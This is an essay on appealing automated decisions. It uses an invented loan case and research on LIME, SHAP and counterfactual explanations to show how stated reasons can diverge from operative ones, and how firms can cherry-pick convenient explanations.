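# Appealing an automated decision when the stated reasons may not be the real ones

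## How an appeal depends on the stated reasons

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help officials make, decisions about particular people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an employer invites an applicant to interview, or an agency pays a benefit. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives a rule from records of past cases and applies it to new ones. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions. A decision subject can often appeal an unfavourable decision. Here, "appeal" covers any procedure for getting the decision overturned, from a complaint to the bank to a lawsuit.

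A person appealing a refusal usually has only the refusal letter to go on, so she argues against the stated reason, which is the factor that the decision-maker names as the ground for the decision. An operative reason is a factor that in fact produced the decision, so that changing it would or could have changed the outcome. When one clerk applies a rule and then writes the letter, the stated and operative reasons are unlikely to differ unless the clerk lies or forgets. In an automated system, one program often makes the decision and another produces the explanation afterwards, so the stated reason may match the operative one closely, partly or not at all.

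### From the file to the decision

The following case is invented. Ana asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's model computes a score from two inputs, both in thousands:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The bank lends to applicants who score at least 40. Ana's file shows an income of 30 and a debt of 10, which gives a score of 60 − 30 = 30, so the bank turns her down. Both figures are wrong. Her income is actually 33 and her debt is 6, which would have given her a score of 48.

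This formula is short enough to explain without a special method, and it is used here because a reader can check every claim about it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes the more usual situation, in which a model takes in dozens or hundreds of properties of each person and returns either a yes or no, or a risk score on which the decision is based. As with the short formula, the model turns inputs into an output, and the decision depends on which side of a threshold the output falls.

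The input data can contain mistakes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a lender's file combines information the applicant entered, information the lender already holds, and information it collects elsewhere, such as court judgments. An employment status can be out of date, a credit history can list the same item twice, or a public record can belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant typically knows only the entries she made herself. Suppose Ana mistakenly entered last year's income, and a credit agency supplied the wrong debt figure. She can find her own mistake by checking her payslips, but she has never seen the debt figure.

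Using a threshold also leads to some wrong decisions, even with correct data and a sound model. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a lender that refuses everyone below a certain probability of repayment will turn away some people who would have repaid. So a mistaken refusal does not by itself show where the fault lies, and the decision subject needs somebody to tell her where to look.

### From the decision to the letter

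A score of 30 contains no reason, so the bank has to produce one separately. Often it uses a post-hoc explanation, which a person or a program produces after the decision, by a method or text separate from the decision process. Bordt and colleagues concentrate on explanations of a single decision about a single person, because there is no general way to summarise everything a complicated model does.

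An attribution explains a model's output by giving each input a number for its share in that output. The number depends on the method used to compute it. In a letter, an attribution might become "your low income counted towards the refusal". A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. With an income of 35 Ana would have scored exactly 40, so the bank can truthfully write that another 5,000 a year would have got her the loan. It could also truthfully write that a third less debt would have got her the loan. Huang and Grote (2026) say in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that, in general, a single decision has many true counterfactuals. They credit *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) with making this form of explanation standard in machine learning.

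Explanations of this sort leave out most of the model. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US lenders give to applicants they refuse. Both include only a few features, since a full list would overwhelm the reader, but they may include different ones. Official guidance on principal reasons suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below other applicants, whereas a counterfactual points to a shortfall small enough that she might correct it. She could follow good advice based on the counterfactual and never learn what had counted most heavily against her.

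Language models, the programs that generate text in answer to a prompt, can also write reasons in ordinary language for their own decisions or another system's. Here, such reasons are called a rationale. Rationales read well, so it is important to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output is mainly plausible, with no guarantee that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) links the fluency of current language models partly to training on human feedback, which equips them to produce coherent narratives. Readers cannot easily check whether a rationale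 is faithful. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either, so they use indirect measures of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these measures can vary across tasks and models.

The explanation then has to fit into a short notice. One sample letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer credit, is a checklist of 23 reasons with a blank line for others. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" are separate items, so a lender could tick the first for Ana and leave the second unticked. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. Ana would not learn from a tick beside income that her file shows 30 or that she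 needed 35.

A lender that used a credit report also tells the applicant on this form that she may dispute errors in the report with the agency that supplied it. The lender adds that the agency played no part in the decision and cannot explain it. If Ana's debt figure came from such a report, the agency can correct the figure but does not know that it affected the decision. The bank knows this, or could find out, but the reason it gave her was income.

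### From the letter to the remedy

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public consultation submissions on a draft set of AI ethics principles for Australia, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. The submissions describe a sequence in which the person learns of the decision and of her right to challenge it, receives an explanation, follows some route to a review, and gets a new decision, which she may be able to challenge in turn. She uses the explanation to judge whether an appeal is worth making and to find grounds for it.

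An appeal depends on the stated reasons more in practice than in law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that under the EU's data-protection regulation, an explanation is helpful for contesting a decision but not required. A person who appeals without one has to guess at the grounds, and with hundreds of inputs she is unlikely to guess well.

Ana also has to decide whether to contest the decision or seek recourse. Contestation is an attempt to have a past decision overturned as wrong. Recourse accepts that decision as correct and means changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote add that recourse supposes a cooperative relation, in which the applicant trusts the advice, while contestation is adversarial, because the decision-maker may have something to lose if the applicant finds the error. The same explanation can be used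 for either purpose, and can serve either badly. If the bank tells Ana that a third less debt would have secured the loan, she might start paying off money she does not owe. She might instead see that the bank's figure for her debt was wrong, but only if the bank told her that figure.

In the invented case the bank tells her only "income too low". She contests, sends in her payslips, and the bank corrects the income. The possible outcomes are these:

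| State of the file | Income | Debt | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the bank first had it | 30 | 10 | 30 | Refused |
| Income corrected | 33 | 10 | 36 | Refused |
| Debt corrected | 30 | 6 | 42 | Approved |
| Both corrected | 33 | 6 | 48 | Approved |

Ana was right about her income but still has no loan. The bank's stated reason was also true, because at a debt of 10 she would need an income of 35, and 33 is still too low. She was 10 points short. The income error had lowered her score by 6 points and the debt error by 12, so she needed to have the debt figure corrected.

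Whether anybody notices depends on the reviewer, which may be an official, a court, a regulator or an expert who examines the system for one of them. Many submissions studied by Lyons and colleagues favoured internal review as the practical option, since the organisation can most easily reverse its own decision. Others wanted an independent body, and conceded that courts are slow and expensive. The standard of proof also matters. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. Ana's payslips are enough for the first but not the second, so the outcome depends on how far the reviewer looks. A reviewer who only checks the disputed item and recalculates will confirm the refusal, while one who asks Ana to confirm every entry in the file will find the debt. A reviewer who relies on the explanation needs to examine that too, because,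 as *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) observes, its usefulness depends on its accuracy and level of detail.

Ana's remedy would be a corrected file and a new run of the model. Such a remedy helps only the person who appeals. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's robo-debt scheme, which for four years raised welfare debts automatically by matching benefit payments against tax returns. A tribunal overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using the system until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful. Many recipients had never contested their notices.

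### How a misleading reason defeats an appeal

Ana's case shows the simplest kind of failure, in which the decision subject rebuts a factor that had little effect on the decision. She uses her effort, and perhaps her only chance of review, to win a point that does not decide the case. The next reviewer may even find the refusal more convincing, since the bank can now show that it looked again with a better income figure and reached the same answer.

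A misleading reason can also hide an unlawful ground for a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that reports only the first reason tells the truth, but Kenji leaves to get more experience, unaware that his race also mattered. Barocas and colleagues argue that explanation methods tend to produce this omission, because those that search for the easiest change will pass over race, which nobody can change. Asking about race directly may not reveal the problem either, since race and sex can matter in combination. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a candidate would have succeeded as a white man, but changing only race or only sex would not have helped.

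Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. The suit depended on the fact that he would have got an interview but for his test results. An applicant who is told only that other candidates had more experience has no reason to think about the test.

Some people never appeal because a plausible reason persuades them that the refusal was right, or at least that it was their own doing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility as an aim because people who receive an explanation want to understand how the decision was made, not to be talked into agreeing with it. Reasons phrased as advice are especially effective at discouraging appeals, since "earn 5,000 more" presupposes that the file is correct. If the refusal was sound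 and the explanation faithful, not appealing saves the applicant some trouble. But plausible reasons discourage people with good cases as readily as people with bad ones, and they can persuade the reviewer too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this may be the worst case.

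Finally, the decision-maker may answer a successful rebuttal with a new reason. Once Ana has corrected her income, the bank can reply that her debts are too high for that income. This would help her if she still has the time and the right to appeal again, because it points to the figure that matters. New reasons are usually less helpful, since a model with hundreds of inputs can supply many of them, and each requires the decision subject to gather different evidence while the refusal stays in force. Lyons and colleagues stress that the burden of pursuing an appeal falls on the individual. Replacement reasons add to that burden, even when the decision-maker gives them in good faith. The bank could do so here, because debt is the most obvious obstacle to Ana's loan once her income is corrected.

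### Ambiguity, error and design

Stated and operative reasons come apart from three sources: ambiguity, error and design.

An explanation is ambiguous when several accounts of a decision are true and the decision-maker has to choose among them. Nothing in Ana's formula makes income rather than debt the reason for her refusal, since a large enough change in either would have reversed it. Even an honest bank must leave something out if it can give only one reason. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that complicated models generally contain no single true reason that even an expert could find.

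Error covers stated reasons that are unintentionally wrong. The explanation program may approximate the model poorly for an unusual applicant, or the bank may have updated the model but not the program. Some errors are clerical. The CFPB warns lenders against ticking the closest item on the checklist when the factor they used is not listed. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant who reads "insufficient credit references" might collect the wrong ones.

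Design means that the decision-maker, or a firm that supplies it, arranges the explanation to serve its own ends. Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank that expects an applicant to use its explanation against it has no incentive to offer real insight and some incentive to make the decision incontestable. The bank can do this without saying anything false, by picking from the many true counterfactuals those that suit it. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for this practice. The aim may also be profit rather than preventing an appeal. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that tells a refused applicant what would qualify her for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender, and lets her assume that no better rate was available.

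When the reason for a decision is ambiguous, it is hard to prove that the decision-maker deliberately chose a convenient one, because it can reply that it had to choose one. Ana would get the same "Income too low" letter from a bank that chose between two true reasons without much thought, a bank whose software attached the wrong sentence to her file, or a bank that knows its debt records are unreliable and would rather not have customers ask about them.

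## Why one decision can yield several different attributions

A bank can have to choose between true reasons even if nobody there wants to mislead Ana, because the methods that produce reasons need settings that the model does not supply. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all run the model on other inputs and compare the results with Ana's. LIME uses artificial applicants who resemble her, SHAP uses a reference group of other applicants, and counterfactual search looks for the nearest applicant the model would accept. Somebody must decide how closely the artificial applicants should resemble her, who belongs in the reference group, and how to measure nearness. Each of these choices can change the reasons in Ana's letter, even though the decision stays the same.

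### LIME and the neighbourhood

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single applicant. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) outline the procedure in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of explanation tools in consumer lending. The software generates artificial applicants, runs the model on each, gives more weight to those closest to the real applicant, and fits a simple formula to the weighted results. With f for the bank's model and z for an artificial applicant, LIME looks for the numbers a, b and c that minimise

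sum over all z of: weight(z) × [f(z) − (a + b × income + c × debt)]²

usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. The coefficients b and c are the attribution.

Ana's bank uses a linear score, so LIME without the penalty would return 2 for income and −3 for debt whatever neighbourhood it used. If the bank instead deducted a flat 30 points from anyone with a debt above 9, Ana would still score 60 − 30 = 30 and be refused. But LIME's result would now depend on the neighbourhood. If the artificial applicants all had debts between 9.5 and 10.5, they would all lose the same 30 points, and LIME would give debt a coefficient of zero. If their debts ranged evenly from 6 to 14, with equal weights, the best-fitting line would fall by about 5 points per thousand, and debt would look more important than income. Each line is the best fit over its own range. A bank using the narrow range would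 tell Ana that her debt did not matter, although the debt deduction is the only thing keeping her below the threshold.

The choice of neighbourhood width is not entirely arbitrary, as Bordt and colleagues cite work on principled ways to choose it and on measuring the uncertainty of the result. But LIME also samples its artificial applicants at random, so the same settings can give different answers on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a controlled comparison of LIME and SHAP, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs.

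### SHAP and the reference group

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. In the simplest version, the reference is a single approved applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how this version produces reasons for credit denials. The software starts with the approved applicant's values, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of replacement.

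The order in which the software replaces inputs matters when they interact. Suppose Ana's bank kept its original formula but also subtracted 10 points for anyone with an income below 31 and a debt above 8. Ana would then score 20, while an approved applicant with an income of 32 and a debt of 4 would score 52. If the software starts with the approved applicant and substitutes Ana's income first, the score falls by 4, then by another 28 when it substitutes her debt. If it substitutes debt first, the score falls by 18, then by another 14 for income. The averages are 9 points for income and 23 for debt, which add up to the gap of 32. The 10-point penalty applies only to the combination, so averaging assigns half of it to each input. This equal split is a convention of the method, and nothing in the bank's model makes it the right one.

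For a model with p inputs, the general formula is

SHAP value of input j = sum over S of: [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction gives each order of replacement equal weight. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the reference group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill the gaps from a background dataset. Changing that dataset changes the quantity the software is estimating, not just the accuracy of the estimate.

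For a linear score, the formula for an input's SHAP value reduces to its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's mean, as Thackshanaramana shows in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). The table applies this to the bank's original formula and the figures in Ana's file, an income of 30 and a debt of 10, with three invented reference groups.

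| Reference group | Mean income | Mean debt | Mean score | Income's share | Debt's share | Ana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | 8 | 66 | −30 | −6 | −36 |
| Applicants with similar incomes | 32 | 4 | 52 | −4 | −18 | −22 |
| Applicants who scored exactly 40 | 38 | 12 | 40 | −16 | +6 | −10 |

Every row is correct, and its two shares add up to the gap. A bank that compares Ana with all applicants will write "income too low", the reason that sent her looking for her payslips. If it compared her with people on similar incomes, it would write "debts too high", which would have pointed her to the error that led to her rejection. Her debt even counts in her favour when she is compared with applicants who only just passed. Ranking LIME's coefficients of 2 and −3 by size would put debt first, but they measure how quickly the score changes as each input changes, whereas SHAP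 values divide up a gap.

US guidance leaves much of this choice to the lender. According to Blattner and colleagues, a lender may compare a refused applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or with the average of all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. For Ana, income ranks first under both of the named comparisons, but her debt counts against her under only one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes reasons for denial by comparing the refused applicant with real applicants who passed, and acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not determine how to pick them. Routine recalibration of the model can also change who is in this comparison group, which could change an applicant's reasons.

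The bank also has to decide what counts as one input. It might treat all the fields about credit cards as a single block, because a letter can list only a few reasons. The block's share does not generally equal the sum of its fields' shares, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence* warns that a bad result for the block does not reveal whether the applicant's balance was too high or her credit limit too low. Rounding an input can also change its share. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an invented lending example in which an applicant's age becomes less important once the software groups ages into ranges. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that, depending on the test condition, grouping ages greatly changed the SHAP explanation but not the predicted outcome for 45% to 94% of people. The predicted outcome changed for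 at most 5.8%. The paper proves that, for SHAP, grouping ages amounts to explaining the same model for a slightly different person against a slightly different reference group. SHAP is therefore working as intended even when the applicant gets a different reason for the same decision.

### Counterfactual search and the distance measure

In Ana's case, a counterfactual search minimises

distance between (30, 10) and (new income, new debt), subject to 2 × new income − 3 × new debt ≥ 40

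The reasons in the letter depend on how the distance formula weighs a change in income against a change in debt. If the software adds up the amounts changed, the smallest change that leads to acceptance is reducing debt by about 3,300, and the letter will mention debt. If it adds up percentage changes, the smallest change is raising income by 17%, since reducing debt alone would require a 33% cut, and the letter will mention income. If it measures straight-line distance between the amounts, the nearest accepted applicant has an income of about 31,500 and a debt of about 7,700, and the letter will mention both.

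Bordt and colleagues list further settings, such as how to trade closeness against a more decisive change in the model's output, and any number of extra penalties. A designer might penalize changes that people find hard to make. This would be sensible for an applicant who wants recourse, but it could hide the error from one who wants to contest the decision, since nobody can tell in advance which entry in the file is wrong.

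### How far the explanations diverge

In 2022 Bordt and colleagues ran simulations to show how much these choices matter on ordinary data. The first used 1994 US census records, with 12 features per person, and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model, a gradient-boosted tree (a large collection of small decision trees whose outputs are added together), was right for 87% of people in the test data. The researchers then used LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals and can derive attributions from them, to explain the model's prediction for one person. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE put the most weight on capital gains.

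There were even more counterfactuals in the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features. With a common type of black-box model, each person had more than 100. The researchers also generated a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical person from a gradient-boosted tree and tested them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision and was about as accurate (74% against 76%). Fewer than half worked for the second model. An applicant who made the suggested changes could therefore still be rejected if the bank had meanwhile switched to a similarly accurate model.

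Attributions also changed between similar models. On records of diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast-cancer dataset, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. Retraining the linear model on randomly shuffled diagnoses made its predictions worthless, yet its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of the properly trained model. SHAP is meant to explain a model's predictions whether or not they are accurate, so an applicant could receive an ordinary attribution from a model that had learned nothing.

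These simulations prove that large disagreements happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the examples in their main figures from the first few people in the test data and published the others alongside them, and some pairs of explanations were fairly similar. Later work has measured the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks, also in 2022. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include the German credit data, reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME can disagree about whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.

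Thackshanaramana kept the explanation method, SHAP, fixed and changed the model. He made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models with identical predictions, and in 35.4% of pairs the rank correlation between their SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. He attributes the gap to interactions, which a tree can represent and a linear model cannot, and argues that more data would not close it. However, he counts predictions as identical if the yes-or-no outcomes match, so two models can refuse the same people and still give them different scores. If their scores were the same for every possible input, SHAP with the same reference group would have to give the same result for both. His finding therefore concerns a lender's choice of model more than any instability in SHAP.

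*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects to treating such disagreements as failures. Two methods with different reference points compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, a disagreement is meaningful only after an analyst has checked that both methods explain the same output, group features the same way and fill in absent values the same way. Ana's table supports this, because its rows answer three different questions and none contradicts another. Bordt and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that the variety of questions was their point. The objection seems right for a developer debugging a model, since she knows which question she asked. A letter that just says "income too low" does not tell Ana which question the bank answered, so she cannot take the question into account when attributions disagree.

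### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even after the bank has fixed all the settings, an attribution may not tell the applicant what she wants to know, such as whether a slightly higher income would have raised her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar methods cannot in general answer this kind of question because of two properties usually considered advantages.

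The first property is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference group. The second is linearity. If a model adds together a separate function of each input, linearity requires each input's attribution to be the one it would get from its own function alone.

The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, each using a different complicated curve. Both give Ana a score of 30, and both give the reference group an average of 60. Under completeness, SHAP must assign her income −30 at both banks, because there is no other input to share the gap. But near Ana's income, the curve might rise at the first bank and dip before rising again at the second. Advice to earn slightly more would then help her at the first bank and harm her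 at the second, even though the attributions are identical.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the applicant and any desired attribution, there is a model that has both, because one can leave the model alone near her and bend it elsewhere until the average comes out right. It follows that somebody who sees only the attribution cannot do better than random guessing if she wants a guarantee that holds for every model of this kind. In statistical terms, let the sensitivity be the chance of detecting some behaviour when it is present, and the specificity be the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. The theorem limits the worst-case values to

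specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for each.

The theorem concerns what SHAP can guarantee and does not imply that SHAP is wrong about most real models. It applies to models flexible enough to bend in the required way, including neural networks of moderate size, but not to linear models like that of Ana's bank, where SHAP gives the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real datasets, five of them tables of features (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and took 20 examples from the test data. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change and, separately, whether they identified the features the network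 was most sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably.

### The tests on consumer credit

The work described so far either proves what can go wrong or measures it on small academic datasets. Blattner and colleagues, of Stanford and the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, tested tools on the task a lender actually has. They published their results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic centre were among the funders, so the industry had some interest in the outcome, though the study does report poor results for some tools.

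The researchers built several credit models from a national sample of credit-bureau records covering 2009 to 2017, and treated anyone with a predicted chance of default above 10% as refused. They picked 3,000 refused applicants and sought the four main drivers of each refusal from five companies that sell explanation tools and from four versions of free software. Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

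Nobody knows the true drivers, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one of them, they took each refused applicant and looked for another person who was as similar as possible on the four named features. If the model accepted this neighbour, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the other test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. They also ran both tests with four features chosen at random. For the complex models, which used hundreds of features, the average results were:

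| Tool | Neighbours accepted | Change in predicted default | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The first row covers four SHAP tools that listed the features with the largest contributions towards default. The listed features beat random features every time, and also beat features closely correlated with them. The other two SHAP tools performed less well. They ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions, which can put a feature that helped the applicant on the list of reasons for refusing her. LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, although it worked reasonably well on a simple logistic regression.

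This is good evidence that some tools find features that matter, and that a lender can tell a good tool from a bad one without knowing the true reasons. Bilodeau and colleagues got a different result, with SHAP near chance and LIME sometimes better, most likely because they tested for something else. SHAP compares an applicant with a whole population, so it should be good at finding what sets her apart from people the model accepts, which is what the neighbour test measures. Bilodeau and colleagues examined small changes to a single feature, where a method that looks only at inputs close to the applicant's has an advantage. The types of model and the data also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive. A bank could still reasonably use SHAP to report why Ana scored below other people, but not to predict what another 1,000 a year would do for her.

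Even good tools did not all give the same reasons. On the complex models, two of the best SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Many of the differences were in fine detail, such as whether a tool named late payments of 30 days or 60 days. When the researchers merged features with similar descriptions, the overlap between the best tools rose to about 2.3 of four. Changing the model made a bigger difference. When the same SHAP tool was applied to the two complex models, only 30% of the features it named were the same. Blattner and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because the models may have learned different patterns.

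The researchers also asked companies for a feasible path to approval within a year, which is a counterfactual search with limits on what people can change. For roughly a quarter to a third of applicants, depending on the model, a company's path shared no features with the drivers that company had named. Two companies' paths for the same applicant usually shared no features (62% of applicants under the logistic regression and 88% under one of the complex models). The researchers did not check whether the differing features were closely related, so these figures may overstate the disagreement. Still, they suggest that the multiplicity Bordt and colleagues found on German Credit also occurs with real American credit records and commercial tools.

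The good results also have limits. Under the complex models, improving the four features identified by even the best tool got only 15% of refused applicants past the threshold, because each feature has a small effect when there are hundreds of them. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask some feature names, so they could not test how lenders translate features into the phrases applicants read. An applicant could therefore still receive a misleading letter when the tool had done well on both tests.

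### Whether a complex model has a true reason

The simulations show only that explanations vary. Bordt and colleagues make the stronger claim that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason. They compare choosing between two explanations to choosing between two ways of clustering the same data, where reasonable people can disagree about which is more correct.

Some explanations of a decision can still be shown to be false. If Ana's bank told her that it refused her because of her postcode, that would be false, because the model does not use postcodes. It would also be false to say that a higher debt would have raised her score, or that an income of 33 would have got her the loan with the rest of the file unchanged. Each of these statements makes a definite claim about what the model does with certain inputs, so running the model settles it, however complicated the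 model is. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether small changes to ten features affect a model's output, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Bordt and colleagues themselves accept that basic checks can rule out bad explanation methods, such as those whose results do not depend on the model at all, but argue that anyone able to run such checks does not need the explanations.

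Income and debt both contributed to Ana's refusal, but the question of which was the main reason has no unique answer because the bank's formula does not rank them. A ranking becomes definite once the bank specifies a method, a reference group and a way of grouping the inputs. With those choices made, income accounts for the largest part of Ana's shortfall against all applicants, and that is as much a fact as her score of 30. The main reason is therefore unclear partly because the question has not been fully specified. The bank still has discretion, because several versions of the question are reasonable and it can look at the answers before deciding which one to ask.

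A letter would be more useful if it included the figures the bank used. With "income too low", Ana can check only her income. Suppose the bank wrote instead that she scored 36 points below the average applicant, 30 because of an income of 30 and 6 because of a debt of 10. Income would still rank first, and the ranking would still depend on the bank's choice of reference group, but Ana would see the debt figure and know that it was wrong.

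## Explanations arranged to conceal the real ground

Ana's bank can work out several true reasons for refusing her before it writes the letter. If it expects her to appeal, it has a motive to pick the reason that gives her the least to argue with. It could also choose a model with the explanations in mind, or build one that misleads anyone who tries to explain it.

### What a decision-maker stands to gain

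Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing from an explanation. Engineers debugging their own model want to find its mistakes, and a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand the results. If two methods give these people different explanations, they can look at both and perhaps learn from each. In an adversarial context, the parties have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank then has to explain its decision to someone who can use the explanation against it. According to Bordt and colleagues, much of the technical research on explanation methods assumes cooperation, while legal discussion is mostly about adversarial cases.

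They also compare machेंines' explanations with those of human experts. People come to trust an expert whose explanations keep turning out to be right, and an expert who expects to be consulted again has a reason not to mislead them. A refused applicant may get only one letter, so she has no earlier ones to compare it with, and the bank loses little if the letter misleads her.

The safest reason for the bank to give is one that is true, lawful, and based on facts the applicant supplied herself. "Income too low" meets all three conditions in Ana's case. "Debts too high" is also true, but it could prompt her to ask where the bank got its figure.

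The two sides' interests are rarely completely opposed, however. A bank loses money when it refuses somebody who would have repaid, so it has some reason to want Ana's debt corrected. The conflict is sharper when an explanation would reveal a problem that affects many people, such as a discriminatory model or an unreliable data supplier, because admitting it to one applicant might lead to claims from all the others.

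Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three kinds of motive for manipulating explanations: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. A carmaker might blame an accident on human error to distract from a flaw in its self-driving system. A recruitment firm might tell a rejected applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and advertise a Python course next to the explanation.

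In one scenario described by Goethals and colleagues, an employer that would prefer not to hire older people gives them worse explanations for their rejections. Younger applicants are told about small changes they could easily make, while older ones are told they would need a very different career history or a different age. The older applicants are then less likely to succeed next time. The model need not be biased, so an auditor who tested only the model could miss the discrimination in the employer's explanations. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that some manipulation could be well meant, for example if a provider avoids explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that unregulated firms should have the power to decide this.

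### Picking a convenient reason

The mildest form of concealment requires no false statement and no change to the model. Suppose Ana's bank knows that its debt records are unreliable. Measuring changes in thousands would identify debt as the reason for its decision, while measuring them in percentages would identify income, so the bank can write percentages into its policy. Its letter will then mention income, and anyone who checks will find that the bank followed its policy.

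In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define a cherry-picked explanation as one that does not come first under the ranking the provider really uses. They call it "omittance" when the provider hides part of its real procedure, for example by looking at the candidate explanations and then announcing a ranking that puts its favourite first.

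In their invented example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Under one counterfactual, she would have got it as a man with an income of €28,000. Under another, she would have got it with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it has to give her the first, which mentions her sex, because it changes two features rather than three. If the lender puts all the features on a common scale and measures straight-line distance, it has to give her the second, which is closer (1.025 against 1.044). Both ranking methods are standard, so the lender can defend either one.

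Goethals and colleagues list other ways of getting a convenient explanation. The provider can switch to a different program or change the settings. Many programs use random numbers, so the provider can also rerun one until it gets a result it likes. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one program's explanation changed only the entry for a bank account, another's changed only the entry for other investments, and a third's changed all 14 features. DiCE, the counterfactual program that Bordt and colleagues used in their simulations, lets the user list the features it may change. If a lender leaves sex off the list, DiCE will never produce a counterfactual that reveals sex discrimination. The lender could plausibly defend this setting, because telling an applicant to be a different sex is useless as advice.

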